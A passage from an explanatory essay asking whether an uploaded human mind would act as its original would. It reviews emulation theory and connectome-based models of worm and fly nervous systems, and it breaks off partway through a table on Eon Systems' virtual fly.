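# Would an uploaded human mind act as the original would?

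## What an uploaded mind is and why it is expected to act like its original

Mind uploading is a proposed technique for copying a person's mind onto a computer by recording their brain in enough detail for a program to reproduce its workings, and then running that program. Nobody has done this with a human or a mouse. The *original* is the biological person whose brain is recorded. The *emulation* is the program that reproduces the brain's components and their effects on one another. The *upload* is the mind that results from running the emulation, an agent that thinks and makes choices. An emulation needs a *connectome*, which is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them, but the map is not itself a program.

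In 2007 a group of neuroscientists, computer scientists and others met in Oxford to discuss what uploading would require. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) developed the discussion into a roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, whose definitions the field still uses. Uploading has three steps: scan the brain, interpret the scan to build a software model, and run the model. The scan would probably destroy the brain. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes a common proposal in which technicians freeze the brain and record its neurons and their connections layer by layer. He did not expect a scanner that could do this without cutting the brain in the near future. There would therefore probably be no living original to compare with the upload, so the comparison would be with what that person would have done.

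Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to match a system's outward results, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the system's internal causes at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model (a program that learns to continue text) trained on someone's diary. The model could write convincing new entries in the diarist's style, but a diary holds far less information than is needed to specify the diarist's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

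### How much detail

A program could copy a brain coarsely or finely. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, which the table groups.

| Level | What the program keeps track of |
| --- | --- |
| 1–3 | Functional modules, brain regions, or the average activity of groups of neurons |
| 4 | Individual neurons: when they fire, and the changing state of their connections |
| 5 | Also ion channels, currents, voltages and the effects of modulating chemicals |
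| 6 | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
| 7–9 | Also proteins, gene expression, and where protein complexes sit in the cell |
| 10–11 | Single molecules, then quantum interactions |

A bare connectome falls short of level 4 because it records which neurons connect but not how readily each one fires. In an informal poll, most workshop participants thought an emulation would require levels 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought the first emulations might need parts of levels 8 or 9. This was the opinion of a small group in 2007, and Zanichelli and colleagues still list the choice of biological detail among the field's central unresolved questions.

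The roadmap also defines levels of success. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and learning without resembling anyone in particular. An "individual" emulation produces activity more like that of one particular brain than like any other's, and keeps most of that person's memories and skills. A higher level is a personalised Turing test, in which people who know the original cannot tell the emulation's responses from the person's. An emulation could meet these standards and still act differently from the original. A copy of a placid woman could be more like her than like anyone else alive and still lose its temper twice a week. Her acquaintances can judge the copy only in the kinds of situation in which they have seen her.

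### The argument for sameness

The reasoning that leads people to expect an upload to act like its original is short:

1. What a person does next depends on the present state of their brain, on the signals reaching it, and on how its parts affect one another (its causal organisation).
2. A good enough emulation starts in the same state and has the same causal organisation.
3. So, given like inputs, the upload behaves as the original would have.

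Sandberg and Bostrom have a more exact version in a footnote. Write x(t) for the state of the brain at time t, I for its inputs and O for its outputs. The brain then follows two rules:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

The computer has a state, X(t), which starts within a small error of the brain's state and changes by the rule X(t+1) = F(I, X(t)). If the computer's outputs stay within some tolerance of the brain's, it is a simulation. If F is also the same rule as f, apart from how the state is written down, it is an emulation. The argument makes assumptions about fidelity (f), inputs (I) and elapsed time (t), and both premises depend on all three.

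If the brain's "parts" are its molecules, few people who think the mind is physical will deny the first premise, that behaviour depends on how the parts interact. A practical emulation would work with neurons or patches of membrane instead, and the premise would then depend on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that a coarse description can predict behaviour without including the finer events beneath it. Computers have this property, since one can predict their logic without following the currents in the chip, but turbulent fluids do not. It is not known whether the brain has it. One warning sign is that stimulating individual neurons can influence sensory decisions. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain lacks scale separation. The second premise also requires the values that the builders enter for each neuron and connection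 to be close to the real ones.

To act like its original, an upload also needs the right inputs. A brain receives hormones and signals from the gut along with sights and sounds, so a person's behaviour depends on what the body sends the brain as well as on how the brain is organised. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that emulating the brain and some parts of the body is enough for accurate behaviour. An emulation might also reproduce the brain's organisation well in the situations where its builders tested it and badly elsewhere, which is why Zanichelli and colleagues grade models by whether they work only on familiar inputs or also on novel ones. An upload would face a novel situation at once, because the original person had never run as a program.

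A brain changes as its owner learns, so a perfect copy of Monday's brain will reproduce Friday's behaviour only if the program also contains the right learning rules, which govern how activity and chemistry alter neurons and their connections. Zanichelli and colleagues also grade models on this, over horizons of seconds, days and years. Small errors also grow. Even a circuit of three neurons can be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start become large ones later, and Sandberg and Bostrom grant that by their strict definition nothing can simulate a chaotic system for long. Their weaker standard requires the emulation's error to be smaller than the noise already present in the brain, so that the upload stays within the range of behaviour expected from the original under the same noise.

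That concession weakens the claim from "the upload does what the original would do" to "the upload does something the original might have done". The range of things the original might have done may be narrow for some choices, but for a person torn between two jobs, it could include taking either one.

### Values, impulses and acts

"It would be just like her" can mean that the upload would have the same values, which are what an agent cares about on reflection and across situations. It can also mean that the upload would have the same impulses, which are momentary urges that may agree or conflict with those values, or that it would perform the same acts.

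A woman decides not to drink on weeknights because she wants to be alert with her children in the morning. On Tuesday she walks past the wine shop and goes home. On Thursday, after a bad night and a quarrel with her manager, she goes in and buys a bottle. Her values are the same on both days, and on Friday she regrets buying the bottle for the same reasons she walked past the shop on Tuesday. But her urge to drink was stronger on Thursday. If the shop had closed early that day, she would have gone home sober despite having the same values and the same strong urge.

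If an emulation reproduced her memories and convictions correctly but got her response to lost sleep slightly wrong, it would answer any question about what matters in life as she would, yet it would behave differently from her after a bad night. Conversely, the language model trained on her diary might produce many of the sentences she would have written without containing anything that corresponds to her reasons.

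A long conversation with an upload is decent evidence about the values it professes but poor evidence about its impulses. Those show when someone is tired, hungry, frightened or tempted, so a tester would have to put the upload in those states. If its conditions hold, the argument for sameness implies that the upload would have the original's values and impulses, because both depend on the brain's organisation. It implies that the upload would act the same way only when the circumstances also match.

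### Chalmers's case and Mandelbaum's doubts

How an upload would behave is a separate question from whether it would be conscious or the same person as the original. This discussion leaves those last two questions aside. Sandberg and Bostrom hold that no strong metaphysical assumption is needed for an emulation to succeed, even at filling a person's social role.

Chalmers gives the clearest argument that an upload can preserve function. He imagines a perfect copy, which he calls a functional isomorph, in which a computational element duplicates the input and output of each neuron and of any other component that matters, including those smaller than a neuron. A visual signal would pass through counterparts of the eye, optic nerve and visual cortex and lead to an action like the original's. He then imagines creating this copy gradually. A tiny machine attaches itself to one neuron, learns to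 reproduce its behaviour and replaces it, and the process repeats until nothing biological remains. If each replacement interacts with its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did, the person's behaviour stays the same throughout.

Chalmers's story assumes from the start that behaviour stays the same. He stipulates perfect components, assumes that computation can reproduce what they do, and uses the result to argue about consciousness. On these assumptions, copying the parts and their interactions is enough to reproduce the original's behaviour. The story doesn't cover imperfect parts. If every artificial neuron fired a little too readily, the errors might cancel out, or they might add up and make the upload restless or rash.

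In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum (2022) mainly criticizes uploads built from the connectome alone, because they leave out parts that affect behavior. These include hormones and also neuromodulators, which are chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how whole groups of neurons respond. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, every neuron and every synapse (the junction where one neuron signals to another) is subject to neuromodulation. In nervous systems generally, modulators can activate or silence an entire circuit. The worm is weak evidence about human character, but Mandelbaum also notes that drugs can quickly bring on sleep, calm or excitement in people, probably without altering the connectome. He concludes that traits such as energy and patience could go missing, and that a very energetic person might find their connectome copy to be "a sickly sloth".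 The copy might keep all the original's beliefs and commitments but behave differently because it lacked the drive to act on them.

His more radical worry is that an upload without desires, however clever, would do nothing on its own, and might not even move from one thought to the next. He bases this partly on the view that wanting something involves feeling a certain way, which is a matter for the debate about consciousness. As far as behaviour goes, an upload should act if it includes the circuits and chemistry that move the original to act, and may well sit idle if it doesn't.

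Mandelbaum thinks that once engineers can copy a whole brain, supplying artificial senses, limbs and some objects to interact with should be a small obstacle. This fits poorly with his own point about hormones, several of which come from the adrenal glands and the sex organs. Virtual limbs would not reproduce the adrenal glands' effect on how someone behaves under stress.

The roadmap can answer the objection about chemistry, since its levels 5 and 6 include modulation and neurotransmitter concentrations. Mandelbaum anticipates this reply. Each step down in scale means more to scan and more to understand, and if uploading required copying a brain molecule for molecule, he judges that it would be unfeasible even in the medium to long term. So the reply preserves the argument for sameness but leaves less reason for optimism about when uploading will be possible. The two sides disagree less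 about conduct than they seem to, because Mandelbaum gives no reason to think that a copy complete down to its chemistry would behave differently from its original. He doubts that any level of detail is both fine enough to keep a person's character and coarse enough to build, and nobody yet has the evidence to settle that for a human brain.

### Where the technology stands in late 2026

A test on a person is a long way off. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, in autumn 2025 complete connectomes existed only for small animals such as the roundworm and the fruit fly. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain was a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human piece was about the same size, 0.00007% of the brain, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its neurons. Nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution,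 and most models still left out neuromodulation. Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, reports that in September 2026 Google Research and the Janelia Research Campus released a map of the male fruit fly's central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons and roughly 125 million connections. Programmers connected it to video games within days, and Mineault (2026) responded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, add that there are not yet enough paired measurements of structure and activity to train a computer to predict a neuron's behaviour from its image. The research roadmap in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) still describes a coarse twin of the mouse brain as feasible within five years and places a functional twin of the human brain on a twenty-year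 horizon. That twin would model a human brain in general, which is one step short of modelling a particular person's brain on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale.

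## Why a complete wiring diagram does not fix what a brain does

Besides showing which neurons connect, a connectome usually records how many synapses join each pair. Technicians make one by photographing slices of preserved brain, each tens of nanometres thick, with an electron microscope and tracing each neuron from slice to slice. The images show shape well and chemistry badly. As Zanichelli and colleagues explain, they reveal very little about which transmitters a neuron releases, which receptors sit at its synapses, or where it has ion channels, the pores that carry a cell's electrical currents. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe further gaps in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, a study of the roundworm. Anyone who wants to turn the map into a running program has to find out several more things:

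- How strong each connection is. The number of synapses is only a rough guide.
- Its sign, meaning whether a signal excites the receiving neuron or inhibits it. Some neurons do both. Starburst amacrine cells in the retina release GABA, which usually inhibits, and acetylcholine, which often excites.
- Its delay, and how long the effect lasts.
- The electrical properties of each cell, such as how much input it needs before it responds.
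- Which chemical signals bypass the synapses. Neurons release neuropeptides (short chains of amino acids) that drift through the surrounding fluid to cells with the right receptors.
- The brain's current state. In a crab's stomach circuit, neuromodulators pick out some connections from a larger set of possible ones, so one anatomy contains several working circuits.

Better scans could supply some of the missing numbers. In expansion microscopy, technicians swell the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve synapses, and attach labels to particular molecules. But Schons (2025) wrote in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that nobody had yet produced a connectome with molecular labels. For now, the builder of an emulation has to estimate most of these numbers.

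### Two neurons with one diagram

A circuit of two neurons is enough to show why those numbers matter. Call their activity x and y. Each neuron would settle at 1 if left alone, and each inhibits the other with strength w:

x = max(0, 1 − wy)

y = max(0, 1 − wx)

Consider two neurons that inhibit each other with strength w, where each one's activity settles at max(0, 1 − w × the other's activity). The "max" keeps activity from falling below zero. At w = 0.5, both neurons settle at about 0.67, since 1 − 0.5 × 0.67 is about 0.67. At w = 2, one settles at 1 and the other at 0, because the active neuron's inhibition exceeds the other's drive and the silent neuron inhibits nothing. The neuron that was more active at the start is the one that stays active. The wiring diagram is the same at both values of w, with two circles and a line from each to the other.

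The circuit's behaviour changes at w = 1. Suppose each neuron's activity moves gradually towards the value on the right of its equation. While both are active, the gap between them changes at the rate (w − 1)(x − y). If w is below 1, the gap closes, and if w is above 1, it widens until one neuron falls silent. So a builder who estimated w at 0.9 when the true value was 1.1 would be wrong by less than a fifth, but would have made a circuit that balances the two neurons instead of one that leaves only one of them active.

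Errors in the other missing items can do the same. If the second neuron's own drive is 0.4 instead of 1, the first neuron wins even at w = 0.5, whichever neuron started ahead. If both drives stay at 1 but both connections excite, the minus signs become plus signs and both neurons settle at 2.

None of this shows how often such errors would matter in a real brain. Most connections may be far from any threshold, and errors in a large network may cancel out. To find out, experimenters need an animal with a complete wiring diagram and neurons they can test one by one.

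### What happened when researchers tested the worm's map

*C. elegans* is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, which researchers had mapped by 1986. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, that map left a major gap in the nerve cord along the belly, and people completed the diagram by assuming that some neurons were typical of others. Researchers have since mapped more worms, and Schons counts nine. If wiring alone were enough to predict a nervous system's activity, it ought to work in this animal.

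Randi and colleagues tested that. They bred worms in which every neuron carried two added proteins, one that activates the cell under purple light and one whose glow tracks the cell's calcium level, a sign of activity. They held each worm still under a microscope, aimed a beam about the size of a neuron at one cell for a fraction of a second, and watched the other neurons in the head. They moved to another cell every 30 seconds, for up to 40 minutes per worm. In 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head.

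A pair counted as functionally connected if stimulating one neuron reliably produced a response in the other, by whatever route the signal took. Only 1,310 pairs, about 6%, met this test. The test was strict, so failing it does not rule out communication, and many of the other 94% remain undecided.

In the worm *C. elegans*, directly connected neurons were more likely to respond to each other than neurons several steps apart. Yet a large fraction of the directly connected pairs met a separate test for being functionally *non*-connected, which required positive evidence that any response was negligible. Knowing that some path links two neurons is even less informative, because any neuron in the worm can reach any other in four steps or fewer, as Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2022) noted in their preprint, *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans*.

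To take indirect routes into account, the team built a computer model of the network. They took connection strengths from the connectome and signs from data on which genes each neuron uses, and based the timing on common assumptions. Then they stimulated the model's neurons in turn, as they had the worm's. Pairs with larger predicted responses tended to have larger real ones. But the model's predictions of how strongly each pair would respond were less accurate than guessing the average every time (R² was below zero).

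To test whether the mismatch came only from bad guesses about the connections' strengths and signs, the team fitted both to the measurements, under some simplifying assumptions and using only the connections on the map. Agreement improved but stayed poor.

Part of the remaining gap came from signals that travel outside the wiring. The team repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms lacking a protein that neurons need to release neuropeptides and some neuromodulators. Signals in these mutants fitted the anatomical model better than signals in normal worms did, though still poorly. One neuron, RID, has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the model predicted that three other types of neuron would not respond to it. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but their responses shrank or disappeared in the mutants. A search across the whole head found 53 pairs of neurons that communicated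 in normal worms and not in mutants, and some of these chemical signals took effect in less than a second. So some neuropeptides carry signals as quickly as synapses do, in addition to having slower background effects.

An emulation could include these signals if someone mapped them, and *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) maps them for the worm. A match between one neuron's peptide and another's receptor shows that the two could communicate this way, but it takes an experiment like Randi's to show whether they do and how strongly.

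There are reasons to be cautious about the worm results. The model's assumptions about timing may be wrong, which would make anatomy look less useful than it is, although the unresponsive wired pairs and the RID result do not depend on the model. The added proteins also slowed the worms to 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres a second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms, and their signalling may have changed too. Randi and colleagues add that signalling by drifting peptides suits a very small animal. Mammals also use neuropeptides, but in a larger brain these signals may be slower, weaker or more local.

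The variability of neural responses probably does carry over to larger brains. The response between the same two neurons varied in size, timing and sometimes sign, both from trial to trial and from worm to worm. The team suspects differences in the worms' internal state, past experience and individual wiring. Averaging over 113 worms removes these differences, so the atlas describes the species rather than any one worm. This averaging is possible only because each neuron has a recognisable counterpart in every other worm. Nobody can pair up the neurons of two human brains this way, so the builders of an upload would have to take their measurements from the one person they meant to copy.

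### Digital worms so far

Programmers have built running models of the worm anyway. One of the most detailed is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. *A Biophysically Detailed C. elegans Circuit as a Task-Agnostic Dynamical Core* (2026) describes its brain as 136 neurons with realistic shapes and fourteen families of ion channel, joined by 1,115 chemical synapses and 786 gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells). The brain drives a simulated body and responds to sensory feedback. The behaviour this reproduces is zigzag crawling, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Schons describes the behaviour of BAAIWorm and an older project, OpenWorm, as "limited and often inaccurate", though he considers both remarkable for the money spent.

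BAAIWorm leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons. All of its connections are synapses or gap junctions, so it cannot simulate signaling by the drifting peptides that Randi and colleagues detected. It is a good model of how a worm might crawl, but it provides little evidence about whether a digital worm would make the same choices as a particular real one.

The 2026 paper also unintentionally shows why performance can be a poor test of a copied brain. Its researchers connected the BAAIWorm brain to a robot, kept the brain's connection strengths fixed, and used demonstrations of the task to train only the software on either side. That software turned camera images into currents for the 15 sensory neurons and the voltages of the 80 motor neurons into robot movements. Worms do not handle objects, so whatever skill the robot acquired came at least partly from the trained software. An upload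 would also need software between its brain and its artificial body, and that software could be the source of a good imitation of the original's manner.

Narrower models fitted to recorded activity have done better. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* covers a core set of the neurons that switch the worm between crawling forward and reversing. When the simulated network ran undisturbed, its forward neurons settled at a higher level than its reversing neurons. Other researchers had also found this bias towards forward movement in the worm's network.

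### Different settings that give the same rhythm

Research on the worm suggests that a builder has to get a great many numbers right, but work on crabs and lobsters suggests that they may not need to be exact. In these animals, a small cluster of neurons drives the rhythmic movements of the stomach. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, each with a different combination of connection strengths and cell properties. Widely different combinations produced almost indistinguishable rhythms. Neuroscientists call it degeneracy when many different settings of a circuit produce much the same behavior.

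This makes copying easier, because a builder who missed the true values might still find a combination that works. Healthy animals may well differ in the same way. But the right rhythm does not prove that the settings are right, and the settings matter as soon as something disturbs the circuit. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) makes this point about single neurons, which can behave alike in isolation despite very different settings, but whose responses to an identical disturbance are highly variable and hard to predict.

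The two-neuron circuit shows how. As before, the original has a drive of 1 and a connection strength of 0.5, so both neurons rest at 0.67. Suppose the copy has a drive of 0.8 and a strength of 0.2. Its neurons also rest at 0.67, because 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.67 is 0.67. An observer could not tell the two circuits apart at rest. If a stress chemical then triples every connection strength, the original's rises to 1.5, which is above the threshold, and one neuron silences the other. The copy's rises only to 0.6, and both its neurons fall to 0.5.

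A person's brain may hold many such near-equivalents, though nobody has measured how many. If it does, an upload could behave like the original through months of ordinary conversation and still react differently to fear, exhaustion or alcohol.

### Why a chip is easier to copy than a brain

People have copied one complicated device, the MOS 6502 processor, from its wiring diagram. This 1970s chip ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Enthusiasts stripped off its casing, photographed it, traced its 3,510 transistors and wrote a simulator accurate enough to run the old games. Jonas and Kording (2017) explain in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* why this worked. The chip has a single type of transistor, and engineers know exactly what it does with any input, so only the wiring was missing. In a brain the parts are the larger problem,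 because the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and they behave partly at random.

Jonas and Kording then studied the simulated chip with the standard methods of neuroscience while it started up three games, to see whether those methods would reveal how it works. They removed the transistors one at a time. In 1,565 cases the removal had no effect, in 1,560 cases none of the games would start, and in the rest some games stopped working and others did not. The transistors in this last group carry out simple steps, such as part of an addition, that one game happened to need and another did not, so it would be a mistake to conclude that any of them is specific to a game such as Donkey Kong.

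Other methods gave similarly misleading results. The activity of a few transistors varied with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, just as neurons in the visual system respond to light, but none of those transistors directly helped set the brightness. A statistical method for detecting influence between regions found some real links but missed one in *Pitfall*, between a part called the accumulator and the registers that store numbers. A method that reduces the activity of all 3,510 transistors to a few patterns correctly identified the chip's clock, but this is far from explaining how the chip computes.

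An emulation with accurate parts could run without a theory of the mind, just as the chip simulator runs for a user who has never heard of a register. Understanding becomes important when the parts are only approximate, because someone then has to decide which details are safe to leave out, and to find the fault if the upload is more irritable than the original. Existing methods might well mislead them, as they did on the chip by picking out transistors that seemed specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording caution against generalising from processors to brains, and they tested the chip only while it was starting games. Even so, there is little reason yet to trust these methods with 86 billion varied neurons when they give misleading answers about 3,510 identical transistors.

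### How much a few recordings could add

If wiring alone is not enough, a builder can add recordings of the living brain. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, worked out when a small number of recordings would be enough. They used pairs of artificial networks, with a "teacher" standing in for the brain. The "student" had the same connections, but the properties of its individual neurons were unknown, including their gain (how steeply output rises with input) and bias (how active they are without input). They recorded some of the teacher's neurons and adjusted the student's neuron properties until its corresponding neurons behaved the same way. Then they checked whether the neurons they had not recorded also matched.

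After training on a small number of recordings, the student matched the activity of the teacher's unrecorded neurons well above chance. The method failed when the student lacked the teacher's connections. The result held for teachers based on two real connectomes, a movement circuit from a fly larva and the circuit that keeps track of an adult fly's heading. The wiring may help so much because knowing it removes most of the unknowns. A network of 300 neurons has 90,000 possible connections, counting a link from each neuron to itself, but only 600 gains and biases.

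The number of recordings needed depends on the dimensionality of the network's activity, not on how many neurons it has. Dimensionality is the number of independent patterns that combine to produce the activity. If a thousand neurons all rise and fall together, the activity has one dimension, and recording a single well-chosen neuron reveals what the others are doing. The theory also indicates which neurons are most useful to record. This is about the most encouraging result available for human uploading, because a brain of 86 billion neurons does not automatically require billions of electrodes.

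The result depends on conditions that no real brain has yet met. The student has the right connections and is the same kind of network as the teacher, and the teacher's neurons exchange no diffusing signals that the student lacks. In the worm, even the best-fitting strengths for the known connections gave a poor match. The two studies are consistent, because Beiran and Litwin-Kumar show how much a builder could do with a correct map of how neurons influence each other, while Randi and colleagues show that an anatomical map does not yet provide this. The theory also does not guarantee an exact copy. "Well above chance" is a useful standard for a neuroscientist choosing where to put electrodes, but it is a low standard for reproducing somebody's character.

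Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, found that prediction from wiring is more likely to succeed where neurons are sparsely connected, as they are in real brains. But Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017) argue in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome* that even the best available wiring data leave realistic network models underdetermined, so modellers must also use facts about activity to narrow the options. The evidence from mammals is thinner. In *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, networks built from a dataset of the wiring and activity of nearly 12,000 mouse neurons outperformed unconstrained networks on decision-making tasks. This shows that mouse wiring is useful, but not that it can predict what the mouse would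 decide.

Nobody knows the dimensionality of a human brain's activity across everything a person does, but it is presumably far higher than in the circuit that tracks a fly's heading. The recordings would also have to come from the living original, before the scan. Schons estimates that the largest single-cell recordings cover about 50% of the neurons in a worm, 2% in a mouse and roughly 0% in a human. Zanichelli and colleagues add that passive recording often cannot settle a model's parameters, so they want experiments that disturb chosen neurons and measure the effect. In the worm, such experiments required altering the animal's genes and slowing it down.

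The conditions under which a brain is recorded also matter. If it contains circuits like the pair that differed only under stress, recordings of a relaxed volunteer in a laboratory would fit both the right settings and the wrong ones.

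## What the simulated fruit flies show

Wiring alone predicted little about how the worm's neurons respond to one another, but it has done better in the fruit fly. In 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published the connectome of an adult female's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues used an earlier release of that map, with 127,400 checked neurons, to simulate the whole brain.

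### How the map became a model

Shiu and colleagues treated every cell as a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, one of the simplest models of a cell that signals in pulses. Input moves the neuron's voltage, and the voltage leaks back towards its resting level. If it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a pulse (a spike) and resets. Two equations describe this:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

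Here v is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting voltage, and g is the input still acting on it, in millivolts. The first equation pulls v towards V₀ + g at a speed set by T, and the second makes the input fade at a speed set by τ. Whenever an upstream neuron spikes, g jumps by

w = number of synapses × sign × 0.275 mV

where the sign is +1 if the upstream neuron excites and −1 if it inhibits.

Every neuron in the model has the same properties, which the team took from earlier work on flies. Each neuron rests at −52 millivolts, fires at −45, then drops back to −52 and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds. T is 20 milliseconds, τ is 5, and a spike takes 1.8 milliseconds to affect the next cell. With these values, one spike through one synapse raises a resting neuron's voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts. A single spike would need to arrive through roughly 160 synapses to make the neuron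 fire, so most firing depends on many spikes arriving close together.

The signs, which mark each connection as excitatory or inhibitory, come from a program that predicts each synapse's transmitter from its appearance in electron-microscope images. The team counted a neuron as inhibitory if most of its synapses seemed to release GABA or glutamate, and as excitatory otherwise. The excitatory group therefore includes neurons that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, about 7% of the total, although these neuromodulators do much more than excite the next cell. Glutamate can either excite or inhibit a fly's neurons, and when the team made it excitatory throughout the model, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding.

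The only number the team fitted was the 0.275 millivolts. They chose it so that driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second made a motor neuron called MN9 fire at roughly 80% of its maximum. MN9 lifts the rostrum, the largest segment of the proboscis, which a fly extends to feed. Because they tuned the model to respond to sugar, its doing so is not much evidence in its favour. Its predictions about which other neurons take part are better evidence, because one constant shared by every synapse could hardly have been tuned to pick them out.

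In a typical experiment, the team made chosen sensory neurons spike at random times at a set average rate, simulated the brain for one second, and recorded which neurons fired. They did this 30 times. Driving the sugar neurons at 200 spikes a second activated 455 of the 127,400 neurons. To test whether the real wiring mattered, the team also randomly shuffled the connection strengths. MN9 responded robustly to sugar in every run with the real strengths, but in only 1 of 100 shuffled versions.

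### Which predictions held in living flies

The team compared the model with earlier experiments and ran new ones, mostly on flies bred so that light would switch chosen neurons on or off.

| What the model predicted about feeding | How often it was right |
| --- | --- |
| Known feeding cell types respond to sugar | 10 of 10 |
| Activating those types triggers the proboscis | 8 of 10 |
| Silencing types known to be needed for the sugar response weakens it by more than 20% | 3 of 5 |
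| New screen: activating these types lifts the rostrum | 10 of 11 |
| New screen: activating these types does not lift it | 91 of 95 |
| Silencing these types reduces the response to water | 5 of 6 |
| Silencing these types leaves the response to water alone | 4 of 5 |

The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons labelled Ir94e would suppress feeding, though not enough to stop the response to strong sugar. This was surprising because earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to low concentrations of salt. Both predictions held when the team activated the neurons in real flies.

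Grooming was a fairer test because nobody had tuned the constant to it. A fly brushes its antennae with its forelegs when something stimulates the touch-sensitive neurons there. Given only those neurons and the output neurons that trigger grooming, the model identified members of each class of intermediate neuron that earlier experiments had shown to be critical. Two groups of touch neurons connect directly to one of these intermediate neurons, called aBN1, through 103 and 78 synapses. Recordings from live flies confirmed the model's prediction that only the group with 103 synapses would strongly activate aBN1, although the synapse counts alone suggest that both groups should activate it. In the model, three inhibitory neurons block the other group's signal, but the team had not yet tested this explanation in a fly.

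Press reports say the model predicts behaviour with 95% accuracy. *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, Human Progress's repost of a later project's announcement, says that the model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". Shiu and colleagues report that 91% of 164 testable predictions agreed with experiment. The 95% most likely comes from their screen of 106 cell types, where the model was right about 101. For each type, the model had to predict whether activating it would make a fly lift its rostrum. Only 14 types did, so answering "no" every time would have scored 87%. The model did better than that by identifying 10 of the 14, with one false alarm. Its accuracy on the testable predictions outside the screen was 84%.

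Some of the model's errors have likely explanations. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, probably because Phantom inhibits a neuron that otherwise inhibits the feeding circuit. The model failed to predict this because its neurons are silent until something stimulates them, so there was no inhibition for Phantom to remove. The model also failed to predict the importance of a cell type called Usnea. The team suspected that Usnea signals with neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. When they disabled a gene that neurons need to process neuropeptides, only in the Usnea cells, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced.

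The contrast with the worm is smaller than these scores suggest. Randi and colleagues tried to predict how strongly each pair of worm neurons would respond. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether a neuron takes part in a well-studied circuit that runs from a taste or a touch to a movement, and they do not expect the model's firing rates to be accurate. A wiring diagram may be a good guide to which neurons take part but a poor guide to how strongly they respond. A person's conduct often depends on that strength, as when two people both feel the urge to answer an insult and only one does.

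### Finding the missing numbers by training

Lappalainen and colleagues used another method to set the numbers that a connectome lacks. Their model covers the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types. The connectome gave the number of synapses in each connection, and data on gene activity showed whether the connection excites or inhibits. That left 734 unknowns, which were the resting voltage and response speed of each cell type and the strength of a single synapse for each pair of connected types. They set these without any recordings of neurons, by showing the network video and adjusting the unknowns until a second, smaller network could decode the direction and speed of motion from its activity.

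The researchers trained 50 models this way and compared them with results from 26 studies of real flies. Taken together, the models correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light increasing or to light decreasing. They also identified the cells known to detect motion. Models with the same wiring but random values for the unknowns got the light preferences right but did poorly on the direction of motion, so training supplied some of the information missing from the wiring map. Jakob Macke, a member of the team, told Michigan Public (2024) that the map shows the routes information could take between two points but not which of them the brain uses.

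The wiring alone did not determine how every cell type would respond. In real flies, a cell type called T4c responds to upward motion. The 50 models all had the same wiring, but T4c responded to upward motion in some, responded to downward motion in others, and had no preferred direction in the rest. The models performed about equally well, with the downward group's average error less than half a percent higher than the upward group's. Measuring T4c in a living fly is enough to rule out the wrong groups, which also corrects the models' predictions for two other cell types.

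This method would be harder to use on a whole person. The motion circuit has a known job, and evolution has presumably made flies good at it, so a network trained to do the job well is likely to resemble the real one. Nobody can specify a comparable task for a person's character. Training an emulation to perform well would push it to do so even where the original person was clumsy, timid or unfair.

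### Eon's fly in a virtual body

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and eats. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The company's engineers, including Shiu, then described how the virtual fly worked in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026).

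| Part | Where it came from |
| --- | --- |
| Brain | The model by Shiu and colleagues: measured wiring, guessed signs, one fitted constant |
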